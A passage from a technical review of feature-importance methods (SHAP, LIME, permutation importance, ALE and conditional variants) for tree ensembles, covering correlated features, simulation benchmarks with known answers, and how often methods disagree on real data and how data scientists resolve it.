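Zhu and Apley's own method, based on accumulated local effects (ALE), indicates that, near the data, the forest relies on x₂ and x₃ roughly as the formula does. The reversal therefore comes from the forest's predictions elsewhere. The method cuts a feature's range into narrow intervals, moves each row's value only from one edge of its interval to the other, and adds up the changes in output along the range, so all the altered rows stay close to real ones. On the same forest it gave 1.69 for x₁, 1.65 for x₂ and 1.24 for x₃, close to the pattern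 in the formula. Zhu and Apley also found that the boosted trees, and especially the forest, predicted much less accurately than the neural network on test rows outside the training region. The table reports only one simulated data set, so it shows that the methods can share errors but not how often they do.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) can't solve the problem of the copied column, because a yes/no feature can't be changed in small steps, and any change to A alone produces a patient whose A and D conflict.

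Agreement between methods also doesn't rule out deliberate concealment. A developer can build a model whose LIME and SHAP explanations both hide the input it uses, and Sarpong and Commey list such manipulation among the known failures of attribution methods.

### Shuffling only among similar patients

Conditional permutation importance avoids many impossible rows by shuffling a feature only among patients who resemble one another on the features correlated with it. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, explain how the original version works inside a random forest:

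1. A statistical test picks out the other features that are associated with the feature of interest.
2. For each tree, the software takes every cut-off the tree uses on those features and extends it across the whole table, which produces a grid.
3. The software shuffles the feature of interest only within the cells of the grid, among patients the tree did not see in training, and measures the rise in error.

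If this worked perfectly on the copied table, it would shuffle A only among patients with the same D. Those patients also have the same A, so nothing would change, and A and D would both score zero. In practice, a tree that never splits on D has no cut-off for D in its grid, so the method shuffles A in that tree without regard to D.

A score of zero is correct if the question is what A adds once D is known. Debeer and Strobl illustrate the choice of question with medical tests. A company that can use only one of two new screening tests should ask how well each predicts the disease alone. If it wants a test to use alongside an established one, it should ask what each adds to that test. Their software lets the analyst choose how strong an association must be before it restricts the shuffling, which brings the score closer to answering one question or the other. *The behaviour of random forest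 permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* likewise concludes that it depends on the application whether the higher unrestricted scores are a bias. In genetics, for example, several correlated markers with high scores can help researchers locate the variant that matters.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, by Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, tests newer versions of permutation importance. One converts each feature's ranks to a bell-curve scale, predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and converts the result back to the original units. The conversion uses ranks, so the new values stay within the range of the data. Another version replaces the feature with a knockoff, a synthetic column that imitates the feature's relationships with the other columns but contains no further information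 about the outcome. Both versions are guaranteed to produce rows with the same distribution as the real ones only if the features' dependence has a particular form, called a Gaussian copula.

The researchers applied both versions to the ten-feature simulation, where the guarantee holds. The scores came close to the theoretical conditional values for linear models and neural networks but varied more for forests. At a correlation of 0.9, each of the two correlated features has a theoretical conditional importance of 0.033, down from 0.167 with no correlation. This is lower than the 0.044 for a feature with half the coefficient. The remedy removes the inflation, but an analyst who reads its scores as the size of a feature's effect will underestimate the effects of correlated features.

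On real data the two versions could give very different importances. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions to Boston house prices. Unrestricted shuffling gave the share of residential land zoned for large lots an importance of about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. Shuffling the prediction errors gave 0.72, and the knockoff version gave 54. The same regression gave one house a SHAP value of 448 for property tax, although the house was worth 8.8 on the same scale. Some of the predictions used to compute that SHAP value were as low as −1000.

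A random forest trained on the same houses was affected much less, because its output is an average of training outcomes and so can't be −1000 for a house. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest plotting a model's predictions before and after the shuffle to detect extrapolation. This plot doesn't reveal the problem in a forest, because both sets of predictions fall in a believable range even if the ranking is wrong.

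These methods also take more computation than ordinary shuffling. The bell-curve version needs an additional regression for every feature, and knockoffs need a model of how all the features vary together. Debeer and Strobl note that users of the original forest version reported long computing times and error messages. These reports led to fixes and to Debeer and Strobl's own faster software.

### Conditional SHAP and the features a model never uses

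Conditional SHAP, which averages over people who share the patient's known values, also stays within the data. But it gives half of A's credit to an exact copy that the model never uses, and some to an imperfect copy. If D matched A for 90% of patients and the model used only A, a patient with A and D both yes would get conditional SHAP values of 0.072 for A and 0.048 for D. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses an example like this to argue that such values can mislead. Zhu and Apley show that when two features have correlation ρ and a linear model uses only one of them, with coefficient β, the unused feature has a mean squared conditional SHAP value of ρ²β²/4.

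Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, conclude that conditional SHAP is based on a mistaken idea of what dropping a feature means. They distinguish a person's real attributes, which may influence one another, from the model's inputs, where changing one leaves the others unchanged. To measure an input's effect on the output, they argue, one should therefore average over the other inputs without conditioning on it, as interventional SHAP does. This argument is persuasive for questions about a fitted model, but it doesn't make the model's behaviour on impossible combinations of inputs any more relevant to patients.

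Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22 and show that adding a redundant column can change the conditional SHAP values of other features. In the three-input model, B and C each have a SHAP value of 0.15 for the patient with all yes answers. Adding an exact copy of C changes the conditional SHAP values to 0.067 for C, 0.067 for the copy and 0.167 for B. B's value rises although B hasn't changed, and C and its copy together have less than C had alone. Two auditors who explain the same predictions using different lists of columns could therefore reach different conclusions about a sensitive feature.

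Exact conditional SHAP is also difficult to calculate because it requires knowing how the missing features vary given every possible set of known ones. Cickovic and Serafino consider it too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use on large tables. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version of SHAP is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

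### Scoring correlated features together

For the copied column, the simplest remedy is to treat A and D as one feature. Three forests could make identical predictions for every real patient while using A only, both columns equally, or D only. The table gives the scores for A and D in each case:

| Measure | Uses A only | Uses both equally | Uses D only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 0.12 and 0 | 0.06 and 0.06 | 0 and 0.12 |
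| Permutation importance | 0.0288 and 0 | 0.0072 and 0.0072 | 0 and 0.0288 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.06 and 0.06 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, A and D as one feature | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Permutation importance, A and D shuffled together | 0.0288 | 0.0288 | 0.0288 |

Interventional SHAP and ordinary permutation importance are the only measures here that show which column a forest uses. The choice of column matters if the hospital might stop recording one of the columns, or if someone might enter A wrongly and D correctly. The conditional and grouped scores are the same for all three forests, but only the grouped scores measure how much a forest relies on the information the columns share.

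The importance of a group of features can't be calculated from their separate importances alone. If the features' effects add up and the model's errors are pure noise, shuffling A and D together raises the error by the sum of their separate importances plus four times the covariance of their two terms. For the forest that uses both equally, that is 0.0144 + 4 × 0.0036 = 0.0288. If the model instead added 0.12A and subtracted 0.12D, each feature would still have an importance of 0.0072, but shuffling them together would not change the error, because the two terms cancel for every real patient. Comparing grouped with single scores therefore reveals both reliance that the single scores hide and apparent reliance that never affects a real patient's prediction.

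A group has to include every feature strongly correlated with its members, because shuffling A and D together preserves the link between them but breaks their links with every column outside the group. The choice of groups also affects the ranking. Shuffling B and C together lowers performance by 0.06, which puts that pair ahead of A and D, whereas A and D come first on joint SHAP if B and C stay separate. Groups are therefore best chosen by what the columns measure, before anyone looks at the scores. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting explanations for groups such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, but they warn that with many correlated columns, defining sensible groups can become a research project in itself.

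## Simulations in which the right answer is known

On real data, nobody knows the correct ranking of features, so comparing SHAP, LIME and permutation importance can show that they differ but not which one is right. In a simulation, researchers choose the answer in advance by writing a rule, such as a weighted sum of the features, and using it to generate the outcomes. They then train an ensemble on these data and compare each method's ranking with the rule.

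A feature ranking can be wrong because the ensemble learned something other than the rule that generated the data, or because the method misdescribed the ensemble. Most published simulations compare only the final ranking with the rule, so their scores combine both kinds of error.

### A weighted sum of 50 features

Cickovic and Serafino published a large simulation of this kind in June 2026. They generated data sets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, some with independent features and some with correlated ones. The outcome was always a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots. They repeated this 500 times and measured the Spearman correlation, for the top ten features, between each method's ranking and the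 ranking by the weights in the sum.

With independent features, every method scored close to 1 and varied little between runs. A weighted sum has no interactions for the methods to treat differently, and 50,000 rows are enough for a model to learn it well.

With correlated features, the median score typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative scores. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest coefficients dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight often moved into the top ten. With ten features, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.63 to differ significantly from zero, so an analyst with a single data set could easily get a ranking with no detectable relation to the rule.

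The median absolute correlation between features was only about 0.20, which Cickovic and Serafino take as evidence that even mild correlation is harmful. But their data, like real credit data, also contained a smaller number of stronger correlations, which may have caused most of the harm. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of mild and strong correlations.

### Poor scores with independent features

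In an earlier study, *On the Trustworthiness of Tree Ensemble Explainability Methods*, Yasodhara, Asgarian and colleagues (2021) found that independent features didn't guarantee good scores. Each simulated dataset had only 300 rows, with 5 to 150 features and random coefficients between −10 and 10. The outcome was 1 if the weighted sum of the features was above its median and 0 otherwise. They compared path-dependent TreeSHAP with gain, a score built into tree software that measures how much a feature's splits improve the fit, but didn't test LIME or permutation importance.

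With five features, the XGBoost models ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 92.6% of the time. SHAP ranked the feature with the largest coefficient first in 50% of runs and gain did so in 44%, compared with 20% expected from a random ranking. Across all features, the Spearman correlation between importance and the coefficients was between 0.3 and 0.4, and it fell to about 0.2 as the number of features grew.

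The small samples probably explain some of this, but the answer key is also at fault. It ranks features by the size of their coefficients, although about half of them are yes/no features and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A feature's influence on the sum depends on how much it varies as well as on its coefficient. Exact SHAP values for the weighted sum itself would give these averages:

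| Feature | Coefficient | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, "yes" for half the rows | 6 | 3.0 |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Yes/no, "yes" for 5% of rows | 10 | 0.95 |

The key would mark this ranking wrong, although it is a correct explanation of the exact rule.

Yasodhara and colleagues also measured how much the rankings changed when they retrained the models. On forest-fire data with 12 features, they retuned the model's settings from a different random seed. The old and new SHAP rankings had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for gain. When they instead added noise to the inputs before retraining, the correlations were about 0.5 for SHAP and 0.2 for gain. Each comparison involves two separately trained models, so some of the change may reflect a real difference in what the models use.

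A stable ranking can still be arbitrary. In another experiment, Yasodhara and colleagues gave the models ten redundant features that predicted the outcome equally well. XGBoost assigned all the importance to the first column with every one of 30 random seeds, because it breaks ties by column order. This ranking is correct for the model, which splits only on the first column, but wrong for the data, in which all ten features are equally informative. Interventional SHAP, LIME and permutation importance would all score the other nine columns at or near zero, so they would agree almost perfectly on this ranking.

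### Rules with one or two relevant features

*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) used two rules to generate outcomes from two features, x₁ and x₂. Under the XOR rule, the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds, so a perfect prediction generally requires both features. Under the NOT rule, the outcome is the opposite of x₁, and x₂ is irrelevant. The study combined each rule with four levels of correlation between the features (0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1) and three levels of noise (none, a quarter or half of the outcomes reversed), which gave 24 data sets of 1,000 rows each.

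They trained decision trees and random forests on these data, with trees at most two tests deep, and charted the explanations for the single trees. They compared six local methods: LIME, another local surrogate method, three versions of SHAP (KernelSHAP, a sampling version and TreeSHAP) and Tree Interpreter, which implements the Saabas method. They did not include permutation importance, which is a global method.

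Their answer key gives x₁ and x₂ equal importance under XOR. Under NOT, it gives x₁ an importance of 1 and x₂ an importance equal to its correlation with x₁. No method matched the key on average, and they went wrong in different ways:

| Methods | Departure from the answer key |
|---|---|
| LIME and the other local surrogate | Gave x₁ and x₂ similar scores under NOT, although x₂ is irrelevant |
| All except the other local surrogate | Scored x₁ above x₂ under XOR |
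| The three versions of SHAP | Under XOR, gave x₂ higher and less stable scores when the features were correlated |
| Tree Interpreter | Changed the most when the outcomes were noisy |

The preference for x₁ under XOR may not be an error. Ayad and colleagues drew x₁ from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and x₂ from one with a mean of 1. If the rule cuts both at zero, x₁ is positive half the time and x₂ is positive 84% of the time. Knowing only x₁ is then enough to predict the outcome correctly 84% of the time, while knowing only x₂ is no better than a coin toss. If the features are independent, exact interventional SHAP values for this rule give x₁ 73% of the total mean absolute SHAP. Permutation importance also ranks x₁ first, because shuffling it makes half the predictions wrong, while shuffling x₂ makes only 27% wrong. Even a perfect model with perfect explanations would therefore not match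 the key, which gives the two features equal importance.

LIME's error under NOT is more puzzling. Without noise, the trees split only on x₁, so a nonzero score for x₂ would be wrong for the trees as well as the rule. But Garreau and von Luxburg proved that default LIME's coefficient for an unused feature approaches zero as the number of perturbed copies grows. Too few copies or different settings could explain the error. Ayad and colleagues advise against using LIME on data with irrelevant features, but given the proof, this result alone is not enough to support that advice.

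### Four real data sets

Ayad and colleagues also compared the six methods on tuned random forests for four real data sets. The right answer is not known for these data sets, so the results show only whether the methods agree.

On the German Credit data, which have 23 features in this study, the three versions of SHAP chose the same top ten features. LIME's top ten included six of them. Two random lists of ten would share 4.3 features on average, and six or more about 16% of the time, so an overlap of six is weak evidence that LIME and SHAP agree more than chance would produce.

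On the Adult Income data, the lowest overlap between any two methods was 90%. That is the lowest overlap possible with only 11 features, so it does not show strong agreement. The order of the features is more informative, and LIME agreed least on order with KernelSHAP, the sampling version of SHAP and Tree Interpreter.

For heart disease, with 13 features, Tree Interpreter and all three versions of SHAP gave the same top ten. KernelSHAP and Tree Interpreter also ranked them in the same order, while LIME's order matched no other method's. For cervical cancer, with 35 features, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP had the same top ten, while LIME and the sampling version of SHAP had the least in common. Agreement among the versions of SHAP is expected, because they all estimate Shapley values. It shows that the software works but is not independent evidence about what the forest relies on.

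### When a correct explanation scores badly

Ayad and colleagues also report how much each model's splits relied on the two features, which makes it possible to compare the key with the models themselves. In the table, each pair gives the shares of x₁ and x₂, with the key rescaled to add up to 1:

| Rule | Outcomes reversed | Correlation | Answer key | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
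| NOT | None | 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.16 |
| NOT | None | 0.9 | 0.53, 0.47 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.61, 0.39 |
| NOT | Half | 0.1 | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| XOR | None | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.69, 0.31 |

These shares come from the improvement in fit at each split, so they don't measure exactly how much the output depends on a feature. But a tree that never splits on a feature can't rely on it.

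Eight of the 24 data sets have half their outcomes reversed at random, which makes the outcomes random and leaves no rule to learn. In the table's example, the tree fitted the noise and split only on x₂. A correct explanation would give x₂ all the importance, but the key gives 91% to x₁, so an accurate method would score very badly. The key is also wrong for the tree trained on noise-free NOT data with a correlation of 0.9. It gives x₂ nearly half the importance, although the tree never uses x₂.

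The forests differ from the rules even without noise. Under NOT with independent features, the forest predicted perfectly but still made some use of x₂. This is probably because the square-root rule leaves only one candidate feature per split when there are two features, so some trees have to start with x₂. A method that gives x₂ a small score may therefore be describing this forest correctly.

The same problem affects the Bank of England simulation. A forest trained on correlated features can split on one feature in place of another that has a large coefficient, and a method that then ranks the substitute higher is describing the forest correctly. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that correlation hides what drives a model's behaviour. Their results are good evidence that it hides the rule that generated the data, but comparing a ranking with that rule's coefficients can't show whether the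 ranking describes the forest. Extrapolation probably causes some of the errors, but the scores don't show how many.

### Explaining the rule itself

To remove the model's own errors, a researcher can skip the training and apply the methods directly to the rule. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, did this with synthetic classifiers whose workings they knew. They measured correctness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. The average scores for LIME and KernelSHAP were:

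| Useful features | Useless features | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.350 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 48 | 0.054 | 0.030 |

No model stands between the rule and the explanation here, so training errors can't be responsible for the low scores. The scores still depend on what counts as the right answer, however. Ragodos and colleagues show why this matters by working out what SHAP and LIME give for a linear rule with independent features. If feature j has coefficient βⱼ, its SHAP value is

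βⱼ × (the patient's value − the average value)

When blood pressure has a positive coefficient, a patient with below-average blood pressure gets a negative SHAP value for it. If the features vary symmetrically around their averages, the cosine similarity between correct SHAP values and the coefficients is zero on average. LIME recovers the coefficients if the analyst turns off binning and uses enough perturbed copies of the case. A benchmark that treats the coefficients as the truth favours LIME by definition.

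The same definition explains much of SHAP's poor record in simulations by Ragodos and colleagues, who generated 100 data sets with linear rules, independent features and no noise. On data sets with more than about 20 features, SHAP values generally had the same sign as the coefficient less than half the time. But for symmetric features, even exact SHAP values for the rule would match the sign only half the time. LIME also matched it about half the time. The definition doesn't explain LIME's errors, which must have come from the fitted models or from LIME's own sampling and settings.

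In a separate simulation of loan approvals with a neural network, researchers divided each SHAP value by the difference between the applicant's value for that feature and the average, which raised the mean Spearman correlation with the rule's effects from near 0 to about 0.6. This correction doesn't suit a tree ensemble, because the ensemble's output moves in steps and has no constant slope to recover. It also becomes unstable when the applicant's value is close to the average.

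Piaggesi and colleagues also tested trained ensembles, using three synthetic tasks with 1,000 rows and four features. The table gives the range of average scores across LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost:

| Task | Measure | LIME | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ssin-2c | Spearman correlation | 0.993–0.995 | 0.257–0.276 |
| ssin-2c | Cosine similarity | 0.992–0.993 | 0.223–0.236 |
| int2-3c | Spearman correlation | 0.008–0.010 | 0.197–0.218 |
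| int2-3c | Cosine similarity | 0.000 | 0.308–0.321 |
| int2-8p | Spearman correlation | 0.081–0.084 | 0.122–0.163 |
| int2-8p | Cosine similarity | 0.244–0.269 | 0.082–0.142 |

LIME is nearly perfect on the first task but useless on the second, where SHAP does somewhat better. On the third, SHAP scores better by rank and LIME by cosine similarity. The type of ensemble makes little difference, so a researcher who tested several ensembles on only one task could confidently make a misleading recommendation.

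These scores compare every row's explanation with one fixed ranking, but correct local explanations can differ from row to row. In the three-input model, exact SHAP values rank B and C first for one patient and C alone for another. A method that reports such differences correctly gets a lower score. Piaggesi and colleagues designed the comparison to evaluate their own explanation method, which scored best on most of the tests.

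### Did the methods agree when they were wrong?

For an analyst who doesn't know the right answer, whether the methods make the same mistakes matters more than how accurate each one is. Different mistakes make the methods disagree, which warns the analyst that something is wrong, but shared mistakes make them agree on a wrong answer that then looks reliable.

Cickovic and Serafino don't report how well the methods agreed with one another, and their accuracy scores only partly settle it. A Spearman correlation is an ordinary correlation between ranks. If two methods have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the rule in the same run, their correlation with each other must therefore lie between

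r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If two methods both score 0.98, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.92. If both score 0.8, it can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1, and at 0.3 it can be anywhere from −0.82 to 1. The methods were therefore right and had to agree when the features were independent, but when the features were correlated, they could have produced the same wrong ranking or quite different ones.

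In Piaggesi and colleagues' first task, disagreement between SHAP and LIME would have warned an analyst that something was wrong, but not shown which method to trust. With four features, any departure from the correct order lowers the Spearman correlation by at least 0.2. LIME's average correlation of at least 0.993 therefore means that it matched the correct order exactly on at least 96% of rows. SHAP's correlation with the correct order was between 0.2 and 0.4, so its correlation with LIME must have been about as low. We can't tell from the low scores on the other two tasks whether SHAP and LIME made the same errors.

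Ayad and colleagues found the opposite among the versions of SHAP, which agreed closely with one another but were the furthest from the known right answer. In Zhu and Apley's simulation, permutation importance and SHAP also made the same error, reversing the order of two correlated features in a random forest.

Ragodos and colleagues found that averaging the SHAP and LIME scores for a single neural network didn't bring them reliably closer to the rule. Averaging over ten networks improved the signs and ranking of LIME's scores but made no significant difference for SHAP. They argue that explaining one model can at best reveal the imperfect pattern that model learned, while different models learn different patterns from the same data. They tested networks rather than tree ensembles, but the reasoning applies to both. If a forest relies on a proxy, SHAP, LIME and permutation importance can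 all correctly show that reliance, and adding a fourth method won't show that the rule never used the proxy.

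## How often the methods disagree on real data, and what analysts do about it

Even without a known rule to check against, researchers can count how often the methods disagree on real data and ask analysts what they do about it. Krishna and colleagues did both in the 2022 paper that named the "disagreement problem".

### A benchmark on defendants and borrowers

Krishna and colleagues used two tabular datasets. The COMPAS data use seven features to describe 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether the COMPAS software had rated each defendant as high or low risk. The German Credit data use 20 features to describe 1,000 loan applicants. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a gradient-boosted model, with 50 trees in each ensemble. They then explained the predictions for 1,482 defendants and 200 applicants held out of training.

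The study compared six local methods, but four need the gradient of the model's output, so they don't work on trees. It could therefore compare only LIME and KernelSHAP on the two ensembles, and the paper reports that they disagreed about as much on the forest as on the boosted trees. Its most striking figures are for other models. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants on the neural network, and LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on an image classifier.

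Even two versions of SHAP can rank features differently. For the German Credit forest that Ayad and colleagues explained, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP gave the same top ten features but ranked only seven of them in the same positions.

Sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement in Krishna and colleagues' benchmark. COMPAS has seven features and so only 128 coalitions, all of which KernelSHAP could use. For LIME, Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 altered copies of each row, after checking that more copies barely changed the result.

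The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because German Credit has more features, which leaves more room for different rankings. Part of that gap would appear even between random rankings, which match in fewer positions when there are more features. They also found that disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for the logistic regression, and suggest that complex models make it harder for any method to find the true explanation. Another possible reason is that complex models tend to have more interactions, which SHAP and LIME credit differently even when both are exact.

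A benchmark like this measures how often the choice of method changes the answer. If LIME and SHAP produce different main reasons for 30% of applicants, a lender that switches methods will change the reason it gives those applicants. The figure doesn't show which method is right for them, or whether the answer the methods agree on is right for the other 70%.

### Different models also give different explanations

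Two published rankings may differ because the researchers explained different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measured this effect by keeping the method fixed and changing the model. With LIME on five data sets, the explanations of two tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.58 for those of a tree-based and a linear model. With SHAP on 24 data sets, the same gap was larger, at 0.26.

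Random variation between runs was much too small to explain these differences. The variance of SHAP values between models was about 20 times the variance between repeated KernelSHAP runs on one model. A hospital that explains a forest with LIME can therefore disagree with one that explains an XGBoost model with SHAP, even if both methods work perfectly. To isolate the effect of the method, an analyst has to apply both methods to the same fitted model and the same rows.

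### Dividing the data where features interact

Laberge and colleagues tested whether interactions cause disagreement in trained ensembles. They used six data sets, covering income, credit default, marketing, house prices, bike rentals and robot arm movements. On each data set, they trained five random forests and five boosted models from different random seeds, for 60 models in all.

The researchers then used small decision trees to divide the rows of each data set into regions where the model had weaker interactions, choosing splits that reduced a measure of interaction strength. They used three such measures and trees one, two or three splits deep, which gave nine partitions per model and 540 in total. Within each region, they compared SHAP, partial dependence and a version of permutation importance that measures changes in the model's output. They did not test LIME.

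Laberge and colleagues measured disagreement as the squared distance between two explanations, which falls whenever the scores get smaller. Predictions vary less within a region than over the whole table, so even random regions reduced disagreement. To rule out smaller scores as the only cause, they also built regions with an ordinary decision tree that groups rows with similar predictions. Those regions shrank the scores the most, but the regions chosen to reduce interactions reduced disagreement more. This is good evidence that interactions cause part of the disagreement in real ensembles. However, the test compared only distances between scores, so the methods could still rank features differently within a region.

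One of the three interaction measures was the distance between partial dependence and permutation importance. The three measures differed significantly in seven of 12 comparisons, and this one left the least disagreement in all seven. That is unsurprising, since it directly minimizes part of what the researchers then measured.

A single ranking can hide a feature's importance. One forest trained on the bike-rental data predicted hourly rentals from the time, the weather and the type of day. "Working day" ranked second by permutation importance and fourth by SHAP, but partial dependence gave it no importance. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on days off, so a working day raises the prediction at some hours and lowers it at others. These effects cancel when partial dependence averages the predictions.

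A simplified model with invented numbers reproduces all three results. At average temperature and in an average year, it predicts these hourly rentals:

| | Rush hour | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| Working day | 600 | 200 |
| Day off | 400 | 400 |

Warm weather adds 70 rentals and cold weather subtracts 70. The later of two years adds 60 and the earlier subtracts 60. All four features are independent, and each takes its two values equally often. The scores below are the typical (root mean square) size of each feature's effect, in rentals per hour:

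| Measure | Hour | Working day | Temperature | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 100 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| SHAP | 112 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Permutation importance | 141 | 100 | 70 | 60 |

Both rows of the first table average 400, so the partial dependence of "working day" is zero. Its effect comes entirely from an interaction with the hour, of 100 rentals. SHAP attributes half of that to "working day" and permutation importance attributes all of it, so the feature ranks fourth under SHAP and second under permutation importance.

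For the real bike data, every partition began by separating working days from days off. One partition of the forest then split each group by time of day. Within the resulting regions, the hour's effect followed a rush-hour pattern on working days and peaked in the afternoon on days off. Temperature had little effect in the early morning but a considerable one later in the day, especially on days off. For the forests that predicted income, the first split always separated married from unmarried people. Being older lowered the predicted chance of a high income for married people but not for unmarried ones, a difference that a single global score for age can't show.

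Other researchers have tried to remove disagreement without looking for its cause. Laberge and colleagues mention one proposal to average the ranks from several methods and another to report only the features that all of them rank near the top. In the simplified bike model, only hour and temperature appear in all three top-three lists. The second proposal would therefore drop "working day", although changing it moves every prediction by 200 rentals, compared with 140 for temperature.

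### Scoring each explanation instead

If agreement can't identify the right method, analysts can instead test each explanation against the model. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, using a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model for each of 32 data sets. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the prediction changes.

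They used two tests of faithfulness. The faithfulness estimate changes features and checks whether the output moves in line with their scores. Selectivity removes features in order of importance and checks how quickly the prediction collapses. A third test, average sensitivity, measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The researchers grouped the models by predictive performance. The table gives the range of the group averages, for cases that all three models predicted correctly:

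| Test | Better score | LIME | KernelSHAP | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | Higher | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity | Lower | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Ablation easily scores best on the faithfulness estimate, while the methods score about the same on selectivity. Pereira and colleagues point out that ablation and the faithfulness estimate both change features and measure the effect on the output, so ablation is almost guaranteed to score well. The same test penalizes correct SHAP values because they can be nonzero even for a feature whose change would not affect the prediction.

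The settings also put LIME and KernelSHAP at a disadvantage. Each had only 200 samples per explanation, although the tables averaged 93 features and one had 1,776. LIME's kernel width was 0.1, whereas the LIME package would use at least 1.5 for tables of this size, and Pereira and colleagues suspect that the width contributed to LIME's erratic scores. For the forests and XGBoost models, TreeSHAP would have avoided KernelSHAP's sampling noise. The benchmark results therefore reflect these settings more than they show which method to use on a tree ensemble.

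More accurate models did not reliably get better explanations. The number of features mattered more for some tests, and had a correlation of 0.71 with how widely an explanation spread importance across the features. KernelSHAP's faithfulness scores were similar for cases that all three models got wrong, so a high score does not indicate that the prediction is correct.

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares faithfulness metrics on tabular classification and finds that they also disagree with one another. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) attribute this disagreement to ambiguity in what a list of important features means. It could mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that those features are enough to produce it.

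Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone with a missed payment or a high card balance, and an applicant has both. An explanation names only the missed payment. If we keep the missed payment and replace everything else with an approved applicant's values, the model still rejects the applicant, so the missed payment is sufficient for rejection. If we instead remove the missed payment and keep everything else, the model still rejects the applicant because of the high balance, so the missed payment isn't necessary. The explanation passes the test of sufficiency but fails the test of necessity, and both results are correct.

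### How data scientists choose

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreed. These figures describe regular users of local explanations, not data scientists in general, and don't cover permutation importance.

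Most interviewees considered two explanations to disagree if they had different top features (21 people), gave a top feature opposite signs (19) or ranked the top features differently (18). Sixteen also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable.

The researchers then ran an online study with another group of 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations, in which two methods explained the neural network's prediction for the same defendant. In half of the responses, participants said the explanations mostly disagreed, and in another 18% they said the explanations completely disagreed. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank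 correlation, according to the paper's appendix. Participants therefore saw disagreement even where the rankings matched unusually well, and the percentages don't estimate how often methods disagree in practice.

Participants who saw a disagreement could choose either explanation or answer "it depends", which they did in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, more often than any other method. Three kinds of reason were common:

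- One method was better in general, because of its theory or because its paper was newer (33%).
- One explanation fitted the participant's intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for tabular data (23%).

None of these reasons involves checking the model. A preference for LIME and SHAP on tabular data can't settle a disagreement between the two. Choosing the more intuitive explanation is riskier, because explanations are often meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. If a forest relies on the admission date, an analyst who trusts intuition will reject the explanation that correctly shows it. One participant gave a better reason with one of the less common answers, "it depends", saying that the choice depended on whether the aim was to compare the person with a baseline or to understand the model's behaviour near that person. This is the main difference between what SHAP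 and LIME measure.

Krishna and colleagues' best-known figure, that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or no method at all, comes from the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm or the package with the best documentation, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. Twelve of 14 people is a small basis for a claim about a profession, and in the abstract of the version they published in 2024, Krishna and colleagues write only that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

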